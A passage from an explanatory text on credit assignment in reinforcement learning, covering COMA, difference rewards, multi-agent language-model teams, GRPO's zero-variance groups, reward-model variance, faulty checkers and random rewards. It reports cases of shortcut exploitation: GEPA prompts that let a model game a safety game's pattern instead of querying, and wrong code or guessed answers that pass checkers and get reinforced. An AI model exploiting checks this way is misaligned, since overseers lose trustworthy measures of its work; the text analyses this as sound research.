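where the sum runs over all the actions b that the agent could have taken, each weighted by its probability π_i(b). This average takes the place of the default action. Suppose that, given what its teammates are doing, the critic predicts a reward of 10 if a soldier attacks and 6 if it retreats, and that the soldier attacks three times in four. The baseline is 9, so attacking has an advantage of +1 and retreating −3.

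This baseline can depend on the teammates' actions, just as a baseline can use recorded bandwidth, because the teammates choose at the same moment as the agent and don't react to its choice. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't change the expected update, even if the critic is inaccurate. Errors in the critic can still bias the update through the other term, Q(s, a). The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and predicts one value for each action of a single agent. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs, whereas a separate output for every combination of actions would require 100,000.

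Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent that could see only a small area. They report that COMA performed significantly better on average than other methods that used critics and than versions of COMA that lacked some of its parts. The best teams were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield and had more powerful commands.

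*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it incorrect to base the critic on the state alone, as this design does, and uses the agents' histories of observations instead. Agents with a limited view act on what they remember, so the same state can lead to different results.

The critic can be hard to learn. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, point out that it learns partly from its own predictions, which keep changing, and must cover every combination of actions. Instead of learning a critic, they subtract a baseline from the immediate reward, using the known reward function or a network trained to predict it. They report significantly better results than other methods, particularly in larger teams.

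The simpler method can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent can open a door, and one step later the team receives a reward of 1 if the door is open, whatever any agent does at that step. No action changes the immediate reward at either step, so the agent gets no credit for opening the door. A critic that predicts future reward would give it credit. Castellini and colleagues' proof that their subtraction never changes the expected update assumes that the agent's earlier action did not affect later states. The proof is sound for single-step tasks. Wolpert and colleagues' general definition avoids the problem by removing everything the agent's action affected, including later events, but this requires knowing what the action affected.

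### Agents that learn at the same time

A teammate that is also learning is a less stable outside factor than the weather, because its behavior changes as it learns. For example, two robots block each other when they meet on the same side of a corridor. Either could have passed by switching sides while the other stayed put. If both learn to switch, they block each other again.

When agents share one reward, their separate policy gradients together form the gradient of the joint policy. If all the agents take a small gradient step at once, the expected reward therefore still rises, apart from sampling noise. This guarantee does not extend to large steps, or to estimates based on how teammates used to behave.

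Tumer and Wolpert met this problem in a simulation with 100 faulty measuring devices. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group, with the aim of minimizing the group's average error. They switched on learning for a few agents at a time and gave recent results more weight, but performance could still get worse at first. Agents that received the team reward struggled to learn. The best results came from subtracting from the team reward its average over the agent's own possible actions, as COMA later did. With 1,000 agents, this beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty.

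A team can remain at a poor outcome even when each agent's credit is accurate. Under the owner's bonus for ten partners, nobody gains by working if the other nine are idle, because one person would need an effort of 10 to reach the target. Similarly, when policies all receive the full team reward, each may already be choosing the best action given what the others do, even though the team would do far better if several of them changed together.

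### Credit in teams of language models

In a team of language models, one may draft an answer, another may run the code and a third may check the result. A single score at the end has to train all of them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* and *The Trace Is the State*, both from March 2026, apply the idea behind difference rewards to such teams.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses the fact that these agents work together by reading and writing a shared text. A program can restore the text as it stood before a message, insert a different message and let the rest of the team continue to the end, so the new score comes from an actual run rather than a critic's prediction. This works only if the program can restore everything that matters, which is difficult if the agents have already sent emails or bought tickets. It also takes many runs. Testing three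 alternatives to each of ten messages takes 30 continuations, and more if the later agents' random choices make a single continuation unreliable.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) objects to the amount of computation this takes, since every continuation may be a long text. Its method reduces the computation by building baselines from the agents' roles and connections, often using only answers the team has already generated. The aim is to prevent free-riding, in which one model relies on another's work.

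Agents that share a reward can free-ride even when they have no reason to avoid effort. If one model solves 90% of the problems alone, a perfect partner can raise the team's success rate by at most 10 percentage points, so the partner has little to learn from. A difference reward stops the partner from getting credit for its teammate's successes, but the partner's own contribution remains small. To train it, the developer may need harder problems or a weaker teammate.

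### When helping a teammate is costly

Agents again bear private costs if the designer gives each one its own payoff. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this situation with a text game. Each of two agents must choose from several options. It can see their values but not which one is unsafe. Only the other agent can find that out, and to do so it must pay for a query and give up the chance to answer a question of its own for a reward. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

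The payoffs below are for an agent under Malenfant's standard settings with a query cost of 0.10. They apply if the agent passes on what it finds and its partner uses the warning correctly.

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but an agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will too. If the cost rises above 0.15, an agent does better by answering its own question, even when its partner is certain to query. But the two would still be better off if both queried, up to a cost of 0.30.

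Malenfant first had existing models play the game without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a team every time, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78% of games, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22% and Fable 5 never. None of the fourteen open-weight models exceeded 27%. Some failures had little to do with incentives, since several models often broke the required format or queried without passing on the answer.

When the penalty for querying rose to 0.30, Sol still queried 70% of the time and Opus 46%. At 0.40, the rates fell to 4% and 13%. Their behaviour in the full game was closer to what benefits the pair than to what benefits a selfish agent, possibly because the game's score averages over both agents.

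A second experiment made the private payoff explicit. The partner always queried, and Malenfant varied the query cost and the model's share of the team reward. A selfish agent should query if its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost, so at a cost of 0.10 it needs a share above 0.45. Across nine costs, the share at which Sol began to query in most cases differed from this prediction by 0.013 on average. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, and 0.030 for Opus. Below the threshold, a model that followed its own payoff didn't query even though a query would have benefited the team, as Holmström's theory predicts.

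Not all the models behaved selfishly, though. Opus queried in 46% of the decisions where this lowered its own payoff, and Fable in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. The experiment therefore shows that a stated loss in payoff can discourage some models from helping, but doesn't by itself determine what a model will do.

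Malenfant then optimised the models' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores and proposes better prompts. Muse's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and Muse's new prompts instructed it to avoid the option with the highest visible value and take the next best. Success with these prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in the same two tests.

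Even a perfect difference reward would have favoured the shortcut in that version of the game, because the shortcut earned the full team reward without losing any of it to queries. The failure was therefore not one of credit assignment. To prevent it, Malenfant developed CREDIT, which trains on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. CREDIT replays each game with and without the query, and gives credit only if the query does better than the agent's best alternative action in every version. This is a strict kind of difference reward that uses the best alternative as the default action.

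With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded every time, whether the pattern was present, absent or reversed. OLMo-7B, a small open model, queried 99% of the time in the original game but succeeded in only 42% of games, because it often failed to pass on or use what it had learned. CREDIT changes the training games, the credit and the order of training at once, so we can't tell from the comparison with GEPA how much the counterfactual credit contributed. The new prompts also made Muse query when it didn't need to. Querying beat the best alternative in 41% of cases in the original game and in only 7% when the pattern was reversed.

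GEPA and CREDIT change a model's instructions, not its weights. Malenfant also trained the weights of open models, but on demonstrations and correct actions, so those runs don't test whether training a model's weights on a shared reward can teach it to cooperate.

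## Language models trained on maths problems of unequal difficulty

A language model trained on mathematics doesn't choose its problems. Some are much harder than others, so how often the model succeeds depends partly on difficulty, which it doesn't control. Difficulty is easier to filter out than a news event or a website failure, because the developer can give the model the same problem many times and compare the results.

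### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A checker program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The checker ignores the reasoning, so this one reward is the only training signal for every step of a solution that may run to thousands of words.

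A leading learning rule for this purpose is GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods get the baseline from a critic network, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same problem:

1. The model writes G answers to one problem. G is often 8.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
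4. The program raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it in answers with a negative one. Larger advantages cause larger changes, up to a limit.

Suppose the model solves a hard problem in two attempts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If it solves an easier problem in six attempts out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore gets more weight on the hard problem than on the easy one, and the reverse is true of a wrong answer.

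Subtracting the group mean removes the differences in average reward caused by problem difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance of the reward over all problems is 0.25. Differences in difficulty account for 0.16 of this, so subtracting each problem's mean leaves 0.09. A single baseline of 0.5 would reward 90% of the model's answers to the easy problems and penalise 90% of its answers to the hard ones.

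This is relative performance evaluation, with the model's other answers taking the place of rival firms. It works especially well here because the answers are all to exactly the same problem and can't affect each other's results.

Including the answer's own reward in the group mean is harmless, although it appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* shows that subtracting the mean of all G rewards is the same as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 and multiplying the difference by (G − 1)/G. The mean of the other rewards is a valid baseline because those rewards don't depend on this answer. With eight answers, the expected update before division by the standard deviation is 7/8 of its usual size and points in the same direction.

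### Groups that teach nothing

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards from such a zero-variance group do not change the model at all. When the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

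p^G + (1 − p)^G

When rewards are compared only within a group of answers to the same problem, a group gives no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p and samples G answers independently, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, that is about 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. It is also 92% at p = 0.99, because swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result.

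The reward for a very hard problem is controllable, because a model that reasoned better would earn it more often. But if eight answers are all wrong and all receive a reward of 0, the rewards don't show which came closest to a solution. The reward is then uninformative for the current policy, like the reward on the "skill" branch before the model has learned to use it. More attempts will eventually help if the model's success rate is 1%, but not if it is exactly zero.

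Zero-variance groups waste computing time but don't bias the update. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average over all groups is still 7/8 of the policy gradient, all of it from the few mixed groups. At p = 0.01, only about one group in 13 is mixed, so the model writes around 100 answers for every mixed group. Larger groups don't solve this problem, because a group of 64 answers takes eight times as much computation and still has a 53% chance of containing no correct answer.

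### Measurements from training runs

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analysed the logs of a GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced zero-variance groups, which contained more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. This would be expected if a model gets better at problems it could already solve but still can't solve the hardest ones.

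In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found lower rates in six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also used groups of eight, but trained on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. Between 28% and 45% of groups had zero variance, and the smallest model had the highest rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 24.8% of groups were entirely wrong and 15.2% entirely correct, so difficult problems produced most of the zero-variance groups.

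In 245 further runs, the rate of zero-variance groups over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. He et al. treat this rate as an early warning, and it may well be useful as one. The correlation is weaker evidence that zero-variance groups cause poor results, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy in other ways.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of whole runs. With groups of eight, an easy problem contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, compared with 2.14 for a problem from the hardest class. The model may therefore have had little chance to learn from some problems that look unlearnable.

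A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how much it can learn. Two models can both average 50%, but one that solves every problem half the time will almost never produce a zero-variance group, while one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others will produce only zero-variance groups.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) observed a related problem in code generation, where the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then applied GRPO to each version. Longer initial training raised the success rate before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but made the model's answers more alike. During GRPO, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts peaked at 0.806 for the version with the least initial training and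 at 0.481 for the one with the most.

For groups of eight, Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups have zero variance once the success rate p falls below 0.083. In one run, the Qwen version with the most initial training had fallen to a success rate of 2% by step 200. All versions of a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started above 35%, and more initial training did it no comparable harm. Zero-variance groups can explain why the Qwen version failed to recover, but a zero update can't by itself make a model worse. Aphale and Liu attribute the further decline to leftover momentum from earlier updates and to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters. The damage may also be smaller than the peak scores suggest, since the two versions ended at 0.597 and 0.553 in a separate evaluation with 128 attempts per problem.

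### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Rewards that differ only slightly can be too similar to teach a model much. This matters for reward models, neural networks that score answers when no program can check them, for instance by predicting which answer people would prefer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly.

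The expected update is given by a covariance, which can't exceed the product of its two variables' standard deviations, so the update is small if the reward barely varies between the answers a model is likely to write. A reward model that scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 ranks every pair correctly but produces only small updates to the policy. One that usually scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but ranks some pairs wrongly, may improve the policy faster.

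Razin and colleagues proved that when reward variance is low, a small initial gradient does not grow quickly, because the surrounding landscape is also flat. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times lower. The result assumes exact gradients, so it holds even without sampling noise.

An experiment on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, used a larger reward model as the true standard. It compared five trained, imperfect reward models with a sixth made by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All six used the same overall scale. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the imperfect ones, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts,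 reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28.

For the first couple of passes, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward under imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their errors. Reward variance therefore determines how fast the policy changes, while accuracy determines whether those changes are improvements. A measure combining variance and accuracy best predicted true improvement in these experiments.

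Reward variance helps here only when it comes from differences between answers. Adding a random number to each reward would also raise the variance, but would only make the updates noisier. The same reward model can suit one policy and not another, since it may distinguish well between a weak policy's answers but give all of a strong policy's answers nearly the same score. Similarly, a model learns most from a maths problem that it solves about half the time.

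### Resampling, reallocating and inventing rewards

Several methods aim to extract more training signal from zero-variance groups. When rewards are 0 or 1, many of them are more alike than their descriptions suggest. For a single problem, the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising the first is, on average, the same change as lowering the second. A method that treats all correct answers in a group alike, and all wrong ones alike, therefore can't find a better average direction for that problem, though it can change how much weight the problem gets and how noisy the update is.

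The simplest remedy is to drop zero-variance groups. They contribute nothing to the update, so dropping them only makes the step larger, because the batch average covers fewer groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces the dropped groups by generating answers to additional problems. Every update then uses a full batch of mixed groups, but the model has to generate many more answers.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that keeping only mixed groups biases the estimated advantages. For example, if the model solves a problem 10% of the time, its average success rate in mixed groups of eight is about 18%, so the problem looks easier than it is. This matters for anyone who uses the advantage of a single answer to measure its quality. The expected update is less affected, because a hard problem gets a larger update when its group is kept, but its group is kept less often. Without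 the division by the standard deviation, these two effects cancel exactly.

He and colleagues propose adding invented rewards to the group's statistics. If all eight answers are wrong, a few invented positive rewards raise the mean above zero, so every answer gets a negative advantage. If all are correct, invented rewards below the real ones lower the mean, so every answer gets a positive advantage. They compared this with the other approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using three runs of each.

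| Method | What happens to zero-variance groups | Accuracy on MATH | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | They stay in the batch and contribute nothing | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Dropping | The program removes them | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| DAPO | The program replaces them with mixed groups | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| Invented rewards | All their answers move up or down together | 74.1% | 1.0× |

He and colleagues acknowledge that the invented rewards introduce a bias. The method gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If the model can never solve a problem, lowering the probability of eight wrong answers only adds noise, because the probability moves to other wrong answers. On GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, He and colleagues report 86.3% for the model before training and 65% to 70% for the four trained versions. Either training made the model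 worse or the scores aren't comparable, so the ranking may be different in a better run.

Another approach is to find out which problems are worth the effort before generating many answers to them. In Pilot-Commit, a method from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a few answers to each of many problems. It then writes the remaining answers only for problems with a success rate from 12.5% to 75%. With batches of 128 problems and 64 answers to each, GRPO generates 8,192 answers per update, Pilot-Commit 12,288 and DAPO 24,576.

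Pilot-Commit generates more answers per update than GRPO but needs fewer updates, so it uses fewer answers in total when groups are large. With 64 or 128 answers per problem, it reached GRPO's best accuracy, or its own where that was higher, with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer answers. With only 16 per problem, the reduction ranged from none to 1.4 times. It also used 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer answers than DAPO in the settings where DAPO reached the target. However, some answers come from a slightly older version of the model. The method also discards groups that contain some signal, so unlike DAPO it shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty.

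A baseline can also use earlier results. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) sorts problems into clusters with similar wording and keeps a running average of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline combines this average with the group's mean, giving the running average more weight when it is more certain. If the model usually solves 30% of similar problems and now fails all eight attempts, each answer gets a negative advantage. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six sets of maths problems was 51.7% with this method and 45.5% with GRPO.

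The historical average adds almost nothing to the expected update because it doesn't depend on the current answers. Mixed groups offset what it adds after a group of failures. The improvement must come mainly from less noise or from weighting the problems differently. BV-Blend also replaces the group's standard deviation with a blended one, and Chang and colleagues do not assume that the result is unbiased.

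Partial credit, by contrast, adds information to the reward. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepare a chain of sub-questions for each problem, with answers that the checker has but the model doesn't see. If the model solves a problem in fewer than half of its attempts, it tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions it answers correctly before its first mistake, and the other half on getting everything right. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, while one that gets the first wrong earns 0. Without partial credit, both answers would have received the same reward, and the difference between their rewards is evidence about their quality.

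For Qwen3-8B, this stage raised average accuracy on four maths and science tests to 65.86%, compared with 55.80% for GRPO. Someone has to prepare valid sub-questions beforehand, and the model has to write a second group of answers for each difficult problem. The model also practises with help it won't have later, so the method relies on the skill carrying over to the original problems, and the test results suggest that much of it did.

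### What the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each problem, which gives different problems different weights. When the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds at a problem, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the update larger. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

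*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for very large groups as 1/√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training raises from the average of p over all problems to the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises most steeply near p = 0 and p = 1. The effect is weaker in small groups, because zero-variance groups contribute nothing and the standard deviation of a mixed group can't be very small. The average weight is then the expected standard deviation of a group divided by p(1 − p).

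| Success rate | Weight with groups of 8 | Weight with very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With very large groups, an increase in the success rate on the hardest of these problems counts five times as much as the same increase on the medium one. With groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much. The measurements in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* fit this calculation. Among mixed groups, the average factor from the division was 2.84 for the hardest problems and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of about 17%.

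Whether this is a defect is debatable. If the model eventually solves every problem, both objectives lead to the same result, and a developer may want extra effort on hard problems in the meantime. But when training time is limited, the division sets priorities that many developers never intended. The division also matters more for rewards that take many values, such as scores for forecasts, where it can change which answer the model is trained to give.

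GRPO also divides each answer's update by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets only a fifth as much penalty per token as one of 200 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This affects which answers training favours on a single problem, whereas dividing by the standard deviation affects only the balance between problems. Dr. GRPO, the version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removes both divisions. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it made wrong answers much shorter while accuracy stayed similar. Because the tests removed both divisions together, they don't show how much the difficulty bias matters by itself.

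### When the checker is wrong

A checker may reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Write FP for the share of wrong answers that it rewards and FN for the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, the group mean removes the constant part, so the errors multiply the signal by the difference between the two:

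J = 1 − FP − FN

If a checker rewards 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, J is 0.6. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker but is 60% as large. At p = 0.5, estimating the update with the same relative precision takes nearly three times as many samples.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the whole course of training under such errors. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the errors only affect how long this takes. If J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. At J = 0, the reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct, so training should produce no improvement on average, although some models have improved their test scores under random rewards.

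False positives do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time and the checker has the error rates above. The checker will reward 10.6% of the answers, but only about 7% of the rewarded answers will be correct. The share of zero-variance groups falls from 92% to about 41%. Most of the new variation is noise, although the fall would look like an improvement to anyone monitoring that share.

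The formula for J also assumes that the checker makes errors at random among wrong answers and among correct ones, but real checkers often repeat the same mistake. Suppose a particular wrong shortcut always passes, every other wrong answer fails, and correct answers pass 70% of the time. If the shortcut makes up 5% of the model's wrong answers, J is 0.65, well above zero. But the shortcut always gets a reward of 1, while correct answers average 0.7, so training favours the shortcut. As it displaces the other wrong answers, FP rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.3.

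*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked for this effect in code generation, in a preregistered analysis of test suites with natural gaps rather than artificial errors. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common on average in any of the three families of runs, which agrees with the theory for positive J, and they became slightly rarer in one family. However, in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks. An average error rate can therefore look harmless while the model is learning to write faulty programs for some tasks.

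False negatives are especially common in mathematics because simple rules fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps the fast rule-based checker and uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers. The rechecks give an estimate of how often the checker rejects correct answers, which the training program uses to correct the update. Language models tend to accept wrong solutions when used as judges, so replacing the rules entirely could trade false negatives for false positives.

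The reference answer may also be wrong. J can then be negative for that problem even if the checker is excellent on the others. If none of the model's eight attempts gives the wrong reference answer, they all fail and the problem does no harm. If exactly one attempt gives it, GRPO assigns that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

A correct answer can be a false positive too, if the developer wants valid reasoning and the model has only guessed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered a geometry problem with "40", showed none of the necessary steps, and received the full reward. To study such cases, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models on one problem at a time. Training on a problem that the model could sometimes solve beforehand usually preserved or improved its accuracy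 on other problems. Training on a problem it had failed in all eight attempts had very mixed effects, and in some cases its accuracy fell below the starting level once it began to earn rewards. In larger runs, training on only the easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full set.

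## Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that specialises in mathematics, with rewards decided by coin toss. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, even though random rewards shouldn't improve a model on average. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points.

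### Five rewards and ten models

All the runs used GRPO with 16 answers per problem. They differed in which answers earned a reward of 1 instead of 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the test problems.

| Reward | Answers that receive 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
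| Wrong | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a final result in a box, as the prompt asks | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is an outside factor, because the other four depend on what the model wrote. Even the reward for wrong answers may contain useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right ones, and that the model has to reason to a definite result to match them.

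The score also eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when each answer had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a random reward. With a chance of zero, every reward was the same, so the model didn't change. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain no rewarded answer, so a batch of 64 problems has on average only one group whose rewards change the model.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more models. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly under random rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which come from other developers, barely improved or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. The gains also depended on the test. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's release, the gains from random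 and other flawed rewards mostly disappeared, while rewards for correct answers kept a clear advantage.

### How clipping can give noise a direction

Shao and colleagues attribute the higher scores to a side effect of clipping, a limit that GRPO places on its updates. GRPO saves computation by making several updates from each batch of answers, eight in these experiments. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, and clipping keeps the later updates from moving it too far.

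For each token, the training program divides the current probability by the probability at the time the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 0.2, clipping works as follows:

- If the answer has a positive advantage and the ratio is already above 1.2, the token adds nothing to the update.
- If the answer has a negative advantage and the ratio is already below 0.8, the token also adds nothing.

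Under random rewards, the advantage doesn't depend on the answer and averages zero. While the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping discards the upward pushes and keeps the downward ones, so the average push is down. Below 0.8, clipping discards the downward pushes instead, so the average push is up.

Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.85 when the model wrote the answer. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never pushes its probability down, but does push it up if it falls below 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping pushes its probability back down after a rise of just over 0.004. Over many batches, likely tokens can gain at the expense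 of unlikely ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

The reward is still independent of the answer. But clipping makes the size of each update depend on the token's probability as well as the reward, so the expected update can be nonzero.

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a simplified model of training, the upper clipping limit tends to lower entropy (a measure of how varied a model's output is) and the lower limit tends to raise it. In their experiments with random rewards and both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell.

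The proof requires one token to be much more likely than the rest, which is common in language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before reinforcement learning, a single token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions. When Park and colleagues started from a network with random weights, which gave tokens nearly equal probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant.

### The habit of writing code

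Strengthening a model's habits raises its score only if those habits lead to correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual habit that Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it could not run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code.

Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase equal to nearly half of the observed gain. The calculation assumes that code works as well on the problems the model used to solve in prose as on those it already solved with code, which may not be true.

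Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code directly, by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One of the OLMo models already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without, so strengthening this habit would not have helped it.

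Park and colleagues found that entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The training therefore made the output of all three less varied, whether or not their habits were useful, which may be why random rewards helped some models and not others.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 as much as before, although its gains on harder tests were smaller. The model also tends to repeat itself, and rewarding it for avoiding repetition raised its score too.

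### Conflicting results without clipping

If clipping causes the improvement, removing it should make the improvement disappear. Shao and colleagues removed it in three ways. In one set of runs, they switched it off in the program. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers produced only one update. The ratio is then always 1, so clipping never applies.

On average, the runs without clipping showed no meaningful improvement. Shao and colleagues tracked the use of code in some of these runs, and it didn't rise as it did with clipping. However, the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to improve. The runs with clipping switched off varied greatly with the random seed, and some reached high scores.

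Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and could harm it.

Chen and colleagues add that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary part cancels out over time under random rewards, while a small bias can accumulate. A steady push one seventeenth the size of the random steps would match their net effect after about 17², or 289, updates. The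 runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against the simpler explanation Park and colleagues favour, that random rewards help by making the model's answers less varied. Entropy, a measure of that variety, rose without clipping and fell with it, and accuracy could improve in both cases.

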